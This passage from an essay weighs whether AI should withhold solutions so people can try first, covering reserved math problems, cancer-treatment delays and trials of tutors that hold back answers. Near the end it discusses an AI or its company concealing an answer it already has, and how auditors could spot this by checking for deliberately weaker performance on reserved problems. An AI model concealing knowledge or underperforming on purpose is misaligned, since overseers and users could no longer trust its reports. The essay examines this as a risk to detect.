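That reply works better for single problems than for a field, because small risks add up. At nine expected deaths each, a year's wait for all 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would cause about 3,300 deaths. Suppose the world has 100,000 research mathematicians, which is a rough guess, and each gains 0.1 QALYs from keeping the problems for that year. Their total gain would equal preventing about 400 deaths, at 25 life-years each. Reserving the field would therefore do more harm than good if the odds that a proof will matter to medicine are 1 in 10,000, but would be just worthwhile if they are 1 in 100,000, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

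It is also hard to keep a field reserved for people. Anyone can give a published open problem to a public model and wait an hour or two, as Anderson (2026) describes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*. Spielman (2026) reports in *The Big Reset in Mathematics* that some people now do this systematically, using AI agents to collect conjectures from the web, pass them to other agents and post whatever comes out. Within two weeks, other people using AI had solved three problems that Spielman had hoped to think about over the next few years. AHM complains that even OpenAI, which had sought mathematicians' advice, ignored the request to leave advanced problems alone. If one lab holds back while everyone else goes ahead, the delay is short, but the field is no longer reserved for people.

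Mathematicians could protect part of what they value without delaying anything. A student can learn a lot from a problem that AI has already solved, but can't build a career on it while universities hire people for being first to solve problems. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments rely more on talks, oral examinations and mentoring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. This wouldn't restore the thrill of being first, but it would let people earn a living by understanding mathematics.

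### Supplying the answer and leaving the rest

In medicine, AI could supply the treatment and leave people to explain how it works, deliver it and ask further questions. The pharmacologist John Vane earned a share of a Nobel Prize for showing in 1971 how aspirin works. Patients had already been taking it for about seventy years, so they did not have to go without it while he looked for the explanation.

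Mathematicians have asked for something similar as a second-best. If labs insist on testing advanced problems on private models, AGMAI wants them to release significant results as soon as possible and help pay for the human work of understanding them. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money, so that labs don't steer the research. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) also expect explanation and exploration to become central now that proofs are plentiful. They list the Riemann hypothesis among the problems AI has helped to solve.

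People might not do the work that AI leaves to them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never writing down the proof, hoping that a young mathematician would finish the job. Bessis now thinks the announcement removed the incentive, because nobody gets much credit for proving what someone else has already claimed. Spielman sees the same problem with badly written AI proofs, and suggests that companies offer important results to interested experts, who would write them up and become the authors. Theorems can usually wait for experts to do this, but with a drug, the company could publish the molecule at once and leave only the explanation to experts.

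Leaving delivery to people can do far more harm. Suppose AI could organize clinics and supplies well enough to get the cancer treatment to everyone over fourteen years instead of twenty. The average patient would get it three years sooner. If AI found the drug but left delivery to people, an extra 3 million people would die, more than three times as many as under the one-year "people first" rule. AI would also have to share what it knows about a drug's dangers, since doctors would otherwise learn about them from injured patients.

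### Requests, emergencies and lasting improvements

When AI helps only those who ask, people still choose whether to use it. This suits private matters such as writing a letter or planning a career, where the person who declines help bears the loss.

AI could instead handle only emergencies and leave everything else to people. If only sudden threats counted as emergencies, people would have to find cancer treatments themselves, even though cancer kills more people each year than the total reported to have died of Covid-19 since 2020, about 7 million. A threshold based on losses, such as 10,000 expected deaths per year of delay, would let AI work on cancer and malaria while leaving archaeology and most mathematical problems to people. AI would also need to prepare between emergencies, for example by studying virology before an outbreak, so that it wouldn't start late.

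Yudkowsky suggested that AI might improve the stable conditions of life and then stop intervening. It might end malaria, cure the common cancers and leave people to live as they like in a safer world. The loss of welfare depends on what AI leaves undone, because people would develop every later treatment at their own, slower pace. The improvements might not last either, since bacteria evolve resistance and even excellent antibiotics would slowly stop working. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* worried that the improved rules might be so complicated that only another intelligence could run them. AI could return whenever a disease changed, but the more often it did, the less free of meddling people's world would be.

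| Arrangement | Expected deaths in the cancer example | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves the whole field alone | 5 million, if people need five more years | All of the research |
| People try first for a year | 0.9 million | A one-in-five chance of finding the treatment |
| AI supplies the treatment and people do the rest | None, or 3 million if AI could have sped up delivery | Explanation, delivery and further questions |
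| AI helps only on request | Almost none if patients can ask, up to 5 million if only researchers can | The choice of whether to use AI |
| AI handles only emergencies | None if cancer counts, 5 million if it doesn't | Everything that isn't urgent |
| AI improves lasting conditions, then stops | None for this treatment, some for later ones | Everything after AI stops |

For cancer, the best choice is probably to let AI supply the treatment and help deliver it while people do most of the explaining. Giving mathematicians a year's head start on the conjecture about prime numbers would reduce welfare so little that their preferences could decide whether to do it.

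### AI tutors that hold back answers

People can benefit from not being helped. Education researchers call the choice between helping learners and letting them struggle the *assistance dilemma* (*AI Assistants Overassist*, 2026), and they have tested several ways of handling it with AI.

The best-known test is the Turkish school trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did worse on the exam. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did 127% better on the practice problems than students who had no AI, and avoided most of the harm to exam results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* says only that the result suggests better design can prevent the harm. The hints also don't seem to have made students better at mathematics than those who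 practised without AI.

Later trials found better results for AI in general. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 experiments and found that learners with access to AI did 0.19 standard deviations better on later tests without it, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. They also reviewed six experiments that steered learners away from simply taking answers from the same tool. Test scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations in four and did not rise in the other two.

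A rule much like "people first" did poorly in a direct test. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the test than students who had only the text. Those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes scored 0.13 higher, which could easily be chance. The economists had predicted that the students who waited would do better than those with the tutor throughout. There was no sign that waiting helped, though the trial doesn't show that it hurt, because the difference between the two AI groups just misses the usual standard of significance.

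Trying first may work better when learners have to produce something. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints about a flawed solution. The share of hints that missed every mistake was 12.5% among students who wrote their own before seeing the AI's, 25% among those who saw the AI's hint at once, and about 45% in the baseline group. The students who wrote first still had the AI's hint when they revised, so the study is better evidence of the quality of their work than of what they could later do alone.

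Helping only those who ask can still leave them less capable. In a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess students, every student got automatic tips at key moments, and half could also press a button for more help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Requests rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last, and students with the button played 24% fewer training games. The gap was still there weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. The students knew that the button was bad for their chess and pressed it anyway. Anyone who wants to protect agency therefore has to decide whether respecting people's choices matters more than keeping them capable.

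Withholding help can also go too far. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial in which tutors supervised LearnLM, an AI tutor from Google that tends to ask questions. Students it helped got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors alone. But the questioning frustrated some students, who lost interest, and one tutor described having to override the AI when that happened.

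In all these trials, the person who goes without the answer is also the one who may learn from working without it. A chess student who loses a training game gives up very little, may win later games as a result, and can quit. When AI holds back a cancer treatment, the researcher gets the practice but the patient goes without the drug. The evidence from tutors therefore supports withholding help only while people are learning and nobody else depends on the result.

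Hospitals could arrange training to meet both conditions. An AI could give its diagnosis to the senior doctor immediately but show it to the trainee only after she had committed to her own. She would still have to struggle with the case, which builds skill, and the patient would not have to wait for her.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

A reserved field may prove useful to medicine. Juhász notes that researchers have already applied dynamics, partial differential equations and a branch of topology to detecting and treating cancer. If a year's wait in a reserved field has a 1% chance of delaying the cancer treatment by a year, the wait causes 10,000 expected deaths. Warning signs include medical papers and patents that cite the field, or a drug developer asking for a solution to one of its open problems. Someone outside the field should watch for these signs, since people in the field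 have a reason to overlook them.

The "people first" period may also keep getting longer. If researchers had a 20% chance of success each year and kept extending the period until they succeeded, the delay would be expected to last 4.5 years and cause 4.5 million deaths. Researchers will often say they are close, and sometimes they will be right. They could name milestones in advance, so that extending the period after missing one would show that the scheme was failing. Having AI start automatically on a fixed date would be safer still.

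Or people might not use the period at all. If everyone knows that AI will publish the answer in December, few researchers may want to start in January. Patients would then wait the full year for nothing. Counting the people working on the problem would reveal this within weeks.

An AI, or the company that runs it, may hide that it already has the answer to a problem reserved for people. Disclosing that an answer exists may discourage people from looking for it, as Bessis's experience suggests. Mathematicians were in that position while AGMAI was advising OpenAI on how to release its model's results, since they knew that answers existed but not what they were. But if the company says nothing, researchers may spend years looking for an answer it already has. Yudkowsky rejects that kind of pretence in his essay because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.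 Teaching an AI to conceal what it knows would also make everything else it reports harder to trust. An outside auditor could look for concealment by comparing the model's performance on reserved problems with its performance on similar unreserved ones. A model that did much worse on the reserved problems would probably be holding something back.

Finally, those who are waiting may have no way to object. AGMAI consists of nine mathematicians and mathematical physicists, and it invited comments from the mathematical community. That is reasonable for theorems, because hardly anyone else is waiting for them. For a cancer treatment, the equivalent would be a committee of cancer researchers deciding how long patients should wait. Patients would need seats on that committee, the power to end the wait early, and a way to apply for help individually, as seriously ill Americans can already ask to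 use an unapproved drug outside a trial. If the committee had never shortened a wait, or if it refused individual requests without giving reasons, patients' objections would probably be having no effect.
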